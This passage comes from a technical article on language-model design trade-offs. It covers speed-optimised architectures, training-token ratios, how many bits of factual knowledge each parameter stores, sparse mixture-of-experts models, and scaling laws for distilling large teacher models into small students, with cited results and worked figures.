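To find better designs, they fixed the number of parameters, layers and training tokens and varied two proportions. One is the model's width d relative to √N. The other, r, is the ratio of parameters in the feed-forward steps to those in the attention steps. Loss fell and then rose again as either proportion increased. They describe this by multiplying the best achievable loss by two correction factors:

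L = (a₀ + a₁ ln(d/√N) + a₂√N/d) × (b₀ + b₁ ln r + b₂/r) × L_best

Once the constants a and b are fitted, a developer can search for the fastest design whose predicted loss is acceptable. The search also covers different ways of sharing the KV cache, which affected loss too irregularly to be included in the formula.

The team trained more than 200 models, most with fewer than 300 million parameters, and tested the method at 1 billion and 3 billion. These are the results for models designed for speed and for copies of the Llama 3.2 design trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

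| | Loss | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 design, 1B | 2.803 | 54.9% |
| Faster design, 1B | 2.804 | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 design, 3B | 2.625 | 61.9% |
| Faster design, 3B | 2.620 | 62.6% |

The faster designs generated up to 42% more tokens per second. The paper also reports an accuracy gain of 2.1 points, but for a different 1-billion-parameter model designed only for low loss. The speedup is useful because it needs no extra training and no forecast of demand. In the Chinchilla example, a similar saving through overtraining (about 30% less compute per token) would require training a model of about 50 billion parameters on 50% more text, using about 6% more training compute. Bian and colleagues did not test models with 7 billion parameters or more, and their law does not cover sparse models.

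The best vocabulary size also depends on how the model will be used. With a larger vocabulary, the same text takes fewer tokens, but scoring every possible next token takes more work. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calculates that the best size is 16,000 tokens if only training counts, but 262,000 if the model serves at least 100 times as much text as it trained on, in batches of 256. In that case, the larger vocabulary roughly halves the inference cost per character compared with a conventional vocabulary of 32,000.

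### Token ratios in practice

Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, especially for small models. The last column of the table below shows the number of served tokens at which each choice would minimize total compute, calculated with the corrected formula.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-to-1 rule | Served tokens that would justify it |
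|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 0.1 trillion |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 1 trillion | 143 | 7 | 3 trillion |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 | 10 trillion |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 6 trillion | 857 | 43 | 52 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 | 65 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 | 190 trillion |

Published ratios need checking because some papers confuse the number of tokens per parameter with the multiple of the recommended ratio. Roberts and colleagues, for example, give Llama 2 7B as about 290 times the recommended ratio, when it has about 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommended ratio. Yano and colleagues (2026) put recent production models at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter.

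The 190 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B are about five times the yearly output that Altman reported for all of OpenAI, but that does not mean Meta trained the model for too long. With the low chip utilization that Sardana and colleagues assume, about 5 trillion served tokens would justify the choice on cost. Anyone can also download the model and run it, so its total use is much greater than what Meta serves. Some developers need a small model however often people use it. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-3, which Educating Silicon puts at 870 tokens per parameter, to fit on a smartphone.

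## Factual knowledge, reasoning and sparse models

Parameter count limits a model's factual knowledge more directly than its reasoning. Longer training and longer reasoning can make up for some missing parameters, but they can't give a model a fact it has no room to store. A model can work out 17 × 24, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened. Storing that year takes about 9 bits if there are about 500 possibilities, because 2⁹ is 512.

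### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit using facts about invented people. They generated up to 20 million names, gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits the collection contained. They then trained models on it from scratch and worked out the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

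Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model's predictions can be used to compress its training strings, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the team added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

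The random strings test counts any improvement in predicting an exact sequence, while the biography test counts only the facts. In the biography test, the model also has to learn how the sentences work and connect each fact to the right name, however the fact is worded. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though Morris and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their models were also small, with at most 20 million parameters in this experiment.

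Capacity per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test in which transformers memorised random labels and had a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The most relevant figure for facts that a user can ask about is 2 bits per parameter.

### What a billion parameters can hold

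At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes.

| Fact about a person | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The facts in each short biography come to about 48 bits, and recording which names are in the collection adds two or three more per biography. The model could therefore store about 40 million of these biographies, or 20 million if each fact appeared only 100 times in training.

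Models store far fewer facts when they are trained on ordinary text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times each fell by a factor of 20. That would leave room for only about a million biographies. Putting a special marker at the start of the useful text, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

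Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. By that estimate, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold at least a seventh of that knowledge. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that training repeats every fact often enough.

No model can remember most of its training text word for word. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 of its 15 trillion training tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training text exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting new text.

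### Recall in real models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models' recall with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The fitted line puts a model with 1 billion parameters at about 24% and one with 1 trillion at about 72%.

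Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, small models improved quickly on reasoning tests.

The choice of questions makes the link between score and model size look somewhat stronger than it is. Bojie Li sorted the questions by testing them on six reference models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% because a smaller model succeeded where a larger one failed. Models that decline to answer when unsure also score lower than their size would suggest. Still, the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a trend across three or four orders of magnitude in size.

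### The best size for knowledge and for code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge and reasoning require different splits of a training budget between model size and data, using code as a stand-in for reasoning. At nine compute budgets, they trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters and looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers. The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less text than the usual optimum, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

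Some of the difference between the best model sizes for knowledge and code came from the training data, of which 58% was rich in facts and 20% was code. Increasing the share of code raised the best model size for code. But knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the two had equal shares. At the smallest compute budget, the best sizes matched only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

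The team measured the practical effect by choosing the model size with different validation sets, the held-out text that developers use to compare models. Validating on web text instead of code raised the chosen size by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget, and by almost 50% with some mixes of training data. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still over 10%.

Moderate errors in model size waste little training compute, about 6% for a model 1.5 times the best size. The bigger problem with a small model is that it can store only a limited number of facts, however long it trains.

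### Where longer thinking helps least

Extra reasoning tokens should help most when a model can derive the answer from what it already knows. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measured this by running 11 models at two or more settings for thinking length. Its 820 problems combine several kinds of reasoning with fairly common knowledge.

GIM, short for Grounded Integration Measure, reports ability in *logits*. Apart from a correction for how strict each AI judge is, the expected score p on a problem follows

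ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a describes how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty scores 50%, and one more logit of ability raises this to 73%. The models on the leaderboard span about three logits.

Moving from medium to high effort raised ability by 0.26 logits on logical reasoning, 0.22 on quantitative reasoning and about 0.12 on world knowledge. On a problem with a = 1 where the model had scored 50%, a gain of 0.26 would raise the score to 56%, and a gain of 0.12 would raise it to 53%. Ability on spatial and intuitive problems rose by 0.42 between low and medium effort, but only by about as much as world knowledge between medium and high, so a small gain doesn't always mean that the model lacks facts.

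Most GIM problems also avoid obscure knowledge, so GIM is not a pure test of recall. Bojie Li's questions isolate recall better. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised accuracy on these questions by an average of 2.3 points, about as much as 40% more parameters would. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts, and there was none on the most obscure ones. Thinking seems to help a model find facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model hasn't stored.

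### Search as a substitute for stored facts

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store everything. Bojie Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which *retrieval* (finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt) succeeded on less popular facts that models failed to recall. Search is a good substitute for parameters on questions such as when a named museum opened.

Looking up facts works less well when it isn't clear from the question which fact matters. One GIM problem includes a letter dated October 1955 and a question about which building hosted the meeting described in the letter. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States did not introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. If a model hasn't learned roughly when ZIP codes began, little in the problem would prompt it to look up the date.

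Search also takes inference compute. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model reads 2,000 tokens of search results and writes a 100-token answer. By the 2N rule, this takes 4.2 trillion FLOP. A 10-billion-parameter model that writes 100 tokens from memory takes 2 trillion, and a 100-billion-parameter model takes 20 trillion. In this example, the small model with search saves compute only if it replaces a model more than about 20 times as large, but it uses less memory than either larger model.

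### Storing more without computing more

Sparse models offer another way to store more facts. Each of their feed-forward steps contains many separate networks called *experts*. For every token, a small set of parameters called the *router*

1. gives each expert a score,
2. selects the k experts with the highest scores,
3. converts their scores into weights that add up to 1,
4. adds together the selected experts' outputs, multiplied by these weights.

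With k = 2 and scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) explains that training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because the router might otherwise send most tokens to a few of them.

Many of the largest open models work this way. The figures for Mistral's Large 4 come from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The French company released the model's weights in October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figures for Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model, come from a review, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

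| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | about 120 billion | 5.1 billion | about 4% |

Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, or 2.1%. The active share of its parameters is higher because every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in Bojie Li's study, has 1.6 trillion total parameters.

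### Scaling laws for sparsity

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use. They extend the Chinchilla formula to

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, and 1 − S is roughly the share that is active. Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × D.

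For a fixed training budget and no limit on memory, loss kept falling as sparsity rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same budget could train them on more tokens. When total size was fixed, there was a best level of sparsity, because a small model that is too sparse does too little computation per token. This best level rose with total size and fell as the training budget grew.

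*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) estimates that at 10²² FLOP, a well-designed model with 3.1% of its parameters active can be more than seven times as compute-efficient as a *dense* (non-sparse) model.

Hardware limits how sparse developers can usefully make a model. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that the sparsest model they considered, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, had the lowest predicted loss for a given number of FLOP. But with very sparse models, chips spend more time exchanging data and so do less useful arithmetic in a given time. For four servers running for five days, a less sparse model had a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

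### Knowledge gains more than reasoning

Sparse models store facts almost as well as dense models of the same total size. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than a dense one, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. It therefore stored about 17 bits of knowledge per active parameter, compared with 2 in a dense model. Bojie Li found the same pattern in 41 real sparse models. Their total parameter counts explained 67% of the variation in recall, while their active parameter counts explained 41%.

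Adding experts to a sparse model improves reasoning less than factual knowledge. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared dense and sparse models trained on 65 billion tokens. At equal total size, the sparse models roughly matched the dense ones on world knowledge but did worse on maths and common sense. The paper also proves that a one-layer sparse model below a certain width can't solve a simple problem about paths in a graph, however many experts it has. More experts let the model store more information, but each token still passes through a narrow network. The proof does not cover models with many layers, which can spread a calculation over several steps.

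Nakamura and colleagues added more experts while keeping the width and the number of active experts fixed. Training loss fell steadily, as did errors on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Results on GSM8K, a school maths test, improved and then sometimes got worse. They were best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for the 125 billion tokens used. Some of the decline may therefore be due to too little training text for the number of parameters, and a developer with more text could add more experts before maths results get worse.

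Neither reinforcement learning nor more inference compute removed the gap between sparser and denser models in those experiments. Abnar and colleagues are more optimistic because written reasoning helped their sparse models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. These results are compatible, since a sparse model may gain a lot from reasoning and still perform worse than one with more active parameters.

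### The memory that remains

Mistral Large 4 needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 49 billion parameters. But at 8 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1,000 GB, compared with 49 GB for the dense model.

Sparsity also makes batching harder. If Kimi K2's router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 88% of the experts in a layer, so the chips have to read most of the model from memory, but each expert processes only about two tokens. Erdil estimates that it takes about 300 tokens to keep an H100 busy, and giving every expert that many would require a batch of 14,400. A large service can reach that by spreading the model over many chips, but a small one often can't.

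A sparse model can be fast for a single user on a personal computer because each token requires reading only the active parameters, but the whole model must fit in memory. When memory is tight, it can be better to use the same parameters more than once per token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs with the same training compute. With 3 GB for parameters, the best design had 8 experts per layer and passed each token through its layers twice. With 10 GB, the best design had 16 experts per layer and passed each token through once.

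## Distillation from a large model into a small one

A sparse model takes little compute to run but still needs memory for all its parameters. Distillation produces a model that needs little of either, by training it (the student) on the output of a larger model (the teacher). Any improvement this brings adds no inference compute, because the student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. The extra compute is used earlier, to train the teacher and to have it process or generate the text that the student learns from.

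### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next. A teacher provides more information, because it assigns a probability to every token that could have come next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard way to use these probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For a language model, the training system

1. runs the same text through the teacher and the student,
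2. takes both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position,
3. calculates the distillation loss, −Σ p(a) ln q(a), where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary,
4. adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss and leaves the teacher unchanged.

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives "mat" 50%, "floor" 30% and "sofa" 20%, while the student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. The distillation loss is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Ordinary training on a text that continues with "mat" would only raise the probability of "mat". The student would have to train on many similar sentences to learn that "floor" is more likely than "sofa".

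The full formula has two more settings, a weight λ and a temperature τ:

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λτ² × distillation loss

The training system divides both models' raw scores by τ before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% into 70%, 22% and 7%, which makes the unlikely options count for more. Dividing by τ also weakens the distillation part of the training signal by a factor of τ², so the formula multiplies that part by τ² to compensate.

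Hinton and colleagues recommended a high temperature and a small weight on the true answers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that a temperature of 1 worked best for language models, and that the distillation loss alone (λ = 1) did about as well as the best mixture. They suggest that language differs from tasks with one true label because many continuations are valid, and the student needs to learn how likely each one really is.

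With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, storing the teacher's probabilities takes 129 KB for each token of text, or about 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11. Giving the ordinary loss a weight of 0.3 brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of that from full distillation.

### Training on text the teacher writes

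Many companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. A developer can still distill such a model by collecting prompts, having the teacher answer them, discarding wrong answers where they can be checked, and fine-tuning the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. This also works when the two models have different tokenizers. The student learns less from each token than it would from the probabilities, because it sees only the token the teacher chose.

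Teacher-written text also contains few of the mistakes a small student model makes, so when the student makes one, it has to continue from a situation its training hardly covered. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

### Grading text the student writes

*On-policy distillation* trains the student on its own text instead. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token. The usual grade for a token, as given in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), is

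grade = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and the others less likely. A token grades 0.69 if the student gives it a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, and −2.3 if the student gives it 50% and the teacher only 5%. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, while this method gives feedback on every token.

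On average, these grades reduce the reverse KL divergence, which is the expected value of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability) over text the student writes. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this measure penalises the student strongly for giving answers the teacher considers unlikely, but hardly at all for never trying some of the teacher's good answers. The student therefore tends to settle on a few kinds of answer that the teacher rates highly. Busbridge and colleagues found that the standard distillation loss consistently worked better than the reverse version on fixed text.

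According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the Qwen3 method with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that when the teacher provides only text, the developer has to derive the feedback from the teacher's answers to the same prompt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another variant, self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen extra information, such as the solution.

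### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size and training of both models, then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The student's loss, L_S, is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus an error from imperfect copying. The copying error shrinks as the student gets more parameters (N) or more distillation tokens (D). It also depends on a factor g, which compares the teacher with the student:

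g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. If the teacher's loss is higher than L₀, g is close to zero and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly, including its faults, but if the teacher is much better, g is larger and the student falls further short of it. The fitted values are A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315 and f₁ = 0.090. A separate fit for ordinary training gives L₀ = 1.220 + (3,355/N^0.408 + 18,186/D^0.431)^0.452.

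The teacher's size and training tokens enter the formula only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Identical students trained with many different teachers had losses that fell on a single curve when plotted against the teacher's loss. The fit for ordinary training gives a loss of about 2.00 both for a model with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 155 billion tokens and for one with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, so the two should be equally good teachers.

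This may not hold for on-policy distillation. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits a law predicting that, of two teachers with the same score, the larger produces the worse student. That study matched teachers by score, whereas Busbridge and colleagues matched them by loss, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

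Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, but improving it further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. The table shows the formula's predictions for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, with every teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.541 |
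| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.452 |
| 2.72 billion | 2.18 | 2.453 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.08 | 2.460 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.468 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.93 | 2.477 |

Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.484. The best teachers in the table lower that by 0.032, and the largest by only 0.007. The formula's typical error of up to 1% is about as large as these differences, so the exact best teacher size is uncertain. However, Busbridge and colleagues also saw the student's loss rise again with larger teachers in actual training runs.

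They use a simple mathematical model to explain why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the target consists of 16 equally important patterns, each with a full strength of 1, and a teacher's total strength, the square root of the sum of its squared pattern strengths, can be at most 2. A small teacher with room for four patterns learns each at full strength, and its error is 3.5. A large teacher with room for all 16 learns each at half strength, and its error is only 2.0. But a student with room for only four patterns copies them at full strength from the small teacher and at half strength from the large one, so its error is 3.5 with the small teacher and 3.6 with the large one. The large teacher does worse here because it has used some of its limited strength on patterns that the student can't represent.

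The gap also appears with other methods. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter one mostly did not help students, and the best average score fell by 1.3%. *SOD* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse under standard on-policy distillation with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Adjusting the weight of the teacher's feedback at each step made the larger teacher better, so part of the gap comes from the training method.

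### What distillation costs

By the rules of 6N FLOP per training token and 2N per token read, distillation takes

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's reading of the student's text, and the teacher's own training. If the teacher already exists and the developer has stored its probabilities, only the student's training remains. Here is that best case for a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with a loss of 2.00:

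| Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.375 | 2.277 |
| 100 billion | 2.240 | 2.204 |
| 1 trillion | 2.142 | 2.137 |
| 10 trillion | 2.103 | 2.108 |

Distillation helps a lot at first, but ordinary training catches up after a few trillion tokens. The exact crossover point is uncertain because the last two rows go beyond the tested range and the differences there are tiny. Busbridge and colleagues find that the crossover comes at a higher compute budget for larger students, which keep improving for longer and so have more to gain from faster learning.

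Distillation has less of an advantage when the compute for running the teacher is included. Training the student on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and running a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher on them takes another 3.1 × 10²⁰. With the same total compute, ordinary training could use 72 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.262, better than distillation's 2.277. Running the equally good 3-billion-parameter teacher takes only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ordinary training with that smaller total would reach a loss of 2.308, so distillation is better in this case. The best teacher for repeated use is therefore an overtrained one, because it takes less compute to run.

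If the developer has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation at almost every compute budget, and about the same loss at very large ones. Distillation makes sense when a teacher already exists, when it will train many students, or when the developer wants to offer the teacher as a product anyway.

Ordinary training always catches up with distillation because a student's size limits how well it can predict text, however it is trained. For 1 billion parameters, the fit puts that limit at a loss of about 2.08. The teacher's probabilities help the student approach the limit faster because they cover many possible continuations at once, while real text gives only one. Enough real text contains the different continuations in their true proportions, so the teacher's estimates are no longer needed. Distillation reaches the same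 limit only with the best possible teacher, since any other is either too weak or too hard for the student to copy.

The argument assumes a large supply of fresh text. Beyer and colleagues found that very long distillation worked best for image recognition, which seems to contradict this argument. But their models saw the same small set of images many times, and Busbridge and colleagues list this repetition among the differences that may explain the disagreement. Busbridge and colleagues did not test training on teacher-written text, and their models did little better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Their law therefore doesn't directly cover teaching small models to reason, the best-known use of distillation today.

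### Distilling reasoning

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these students. To see whether they needed a teacher at all, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for single attempts:

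| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled, 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32B | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
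| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and even the distilled 7B model beat it on AIME. The comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, so it shows the value of already having a teacher.

Reinforcement learning on its own can also fail in small models. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7B model and a sparse 16B one. As the models' answers got longer, they became repetitive, and AIME scores barely improved. A 7B model specialised in maths did better, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

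The advantage of distillation varies a lot between studies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that Mistral's distilled 24B model averaged 60.7, against 58.9 for one trained only by reinforcement learning, a gap of 1.8 points. DeepSeek's gap was 13 points, averaged over the four tests above. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning usually beat distillation when both used the same maths questions, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

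### Long traces and small students

A strong reasoner's long traces can be too difficult for a small student model to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared long reasoning traces with short solutions, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five maths tests.

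| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long traces. The two smallest students also did better with the small teacher. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone achieved.

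Size may not be the only cause. A 1.5B model specialised in maths had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general 1.5B model, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow such traces. More data may also reduce the difficulty, since DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well after training on more than 100 times as many samples.

A stronger teacher of the same kind can also have little to add, even if it scores higher on tests. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover. In tests that distilled weaker models into stronger ones, teachers from the same family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were practically equivalent for the student.

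### Do students copy ability or only style?

The best-known objection to distillation predates these reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and similar material. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but that model's scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving stayed flat or fell.

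The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who lacked expertise or time could easily miss the errors in these confident answers.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trained separate models on them.

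| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. Imitating a model that knows more may even teach the student to guess. They conclude that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data, and that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take a far larger and more varied dataset.

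DeepSeek's results counter much of this objection for mathematics and programming. AIME answers are numbers, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score, and the distilled models still made large gains. They trained on worked reasoning, with far more examples than the 6,000 imitation questions, and started from stronger base models than LLaMA. The base model still matters a great deal, since the 1.5B student scored 29% on AIME and the 32B student scored 73% after training on the same data.

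Students still spend much of their training on style. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned students on long traces, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Some of this may be useful, because "wait" often introduces a check of earlier work. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* that the feedback in on-policy distillation was 3.5 times as strong on style-related tokens as on mathematical ones.

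One variant of on-policy distillation sets the size of each update by how far the student has already moved from its pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to confirm the update's direction. Across five teacher-student pairs, this raised average scores on six maths tests by 7.8 to 10.4 points over standard on-policy distillation. Much of what the students learned from the standard method therefore did little to help them answer correctly.

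The objection is still strong for factual knowledge. Fine-tuning adds no parameters, so a small student still can't store everything a large teacher knows. The distilled 1.5B model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on GPQA, which depends more on specialist knowledge. Its GPQA score was 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

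## Specialised small models on narrow tasks

A small model can't store as much knowledge as a large one, but many jobs need very little of that knowledge. The best candidates are narrow tasks with inputs that vary only within limits, outputs that someone can check against a known answer, and demand steady enough to justify training a specialised model. Airbnb, for example, checks whether content on its site breaks its pricing and payment rules, a yes-or-no question that it needs answered thousands of times a minute.

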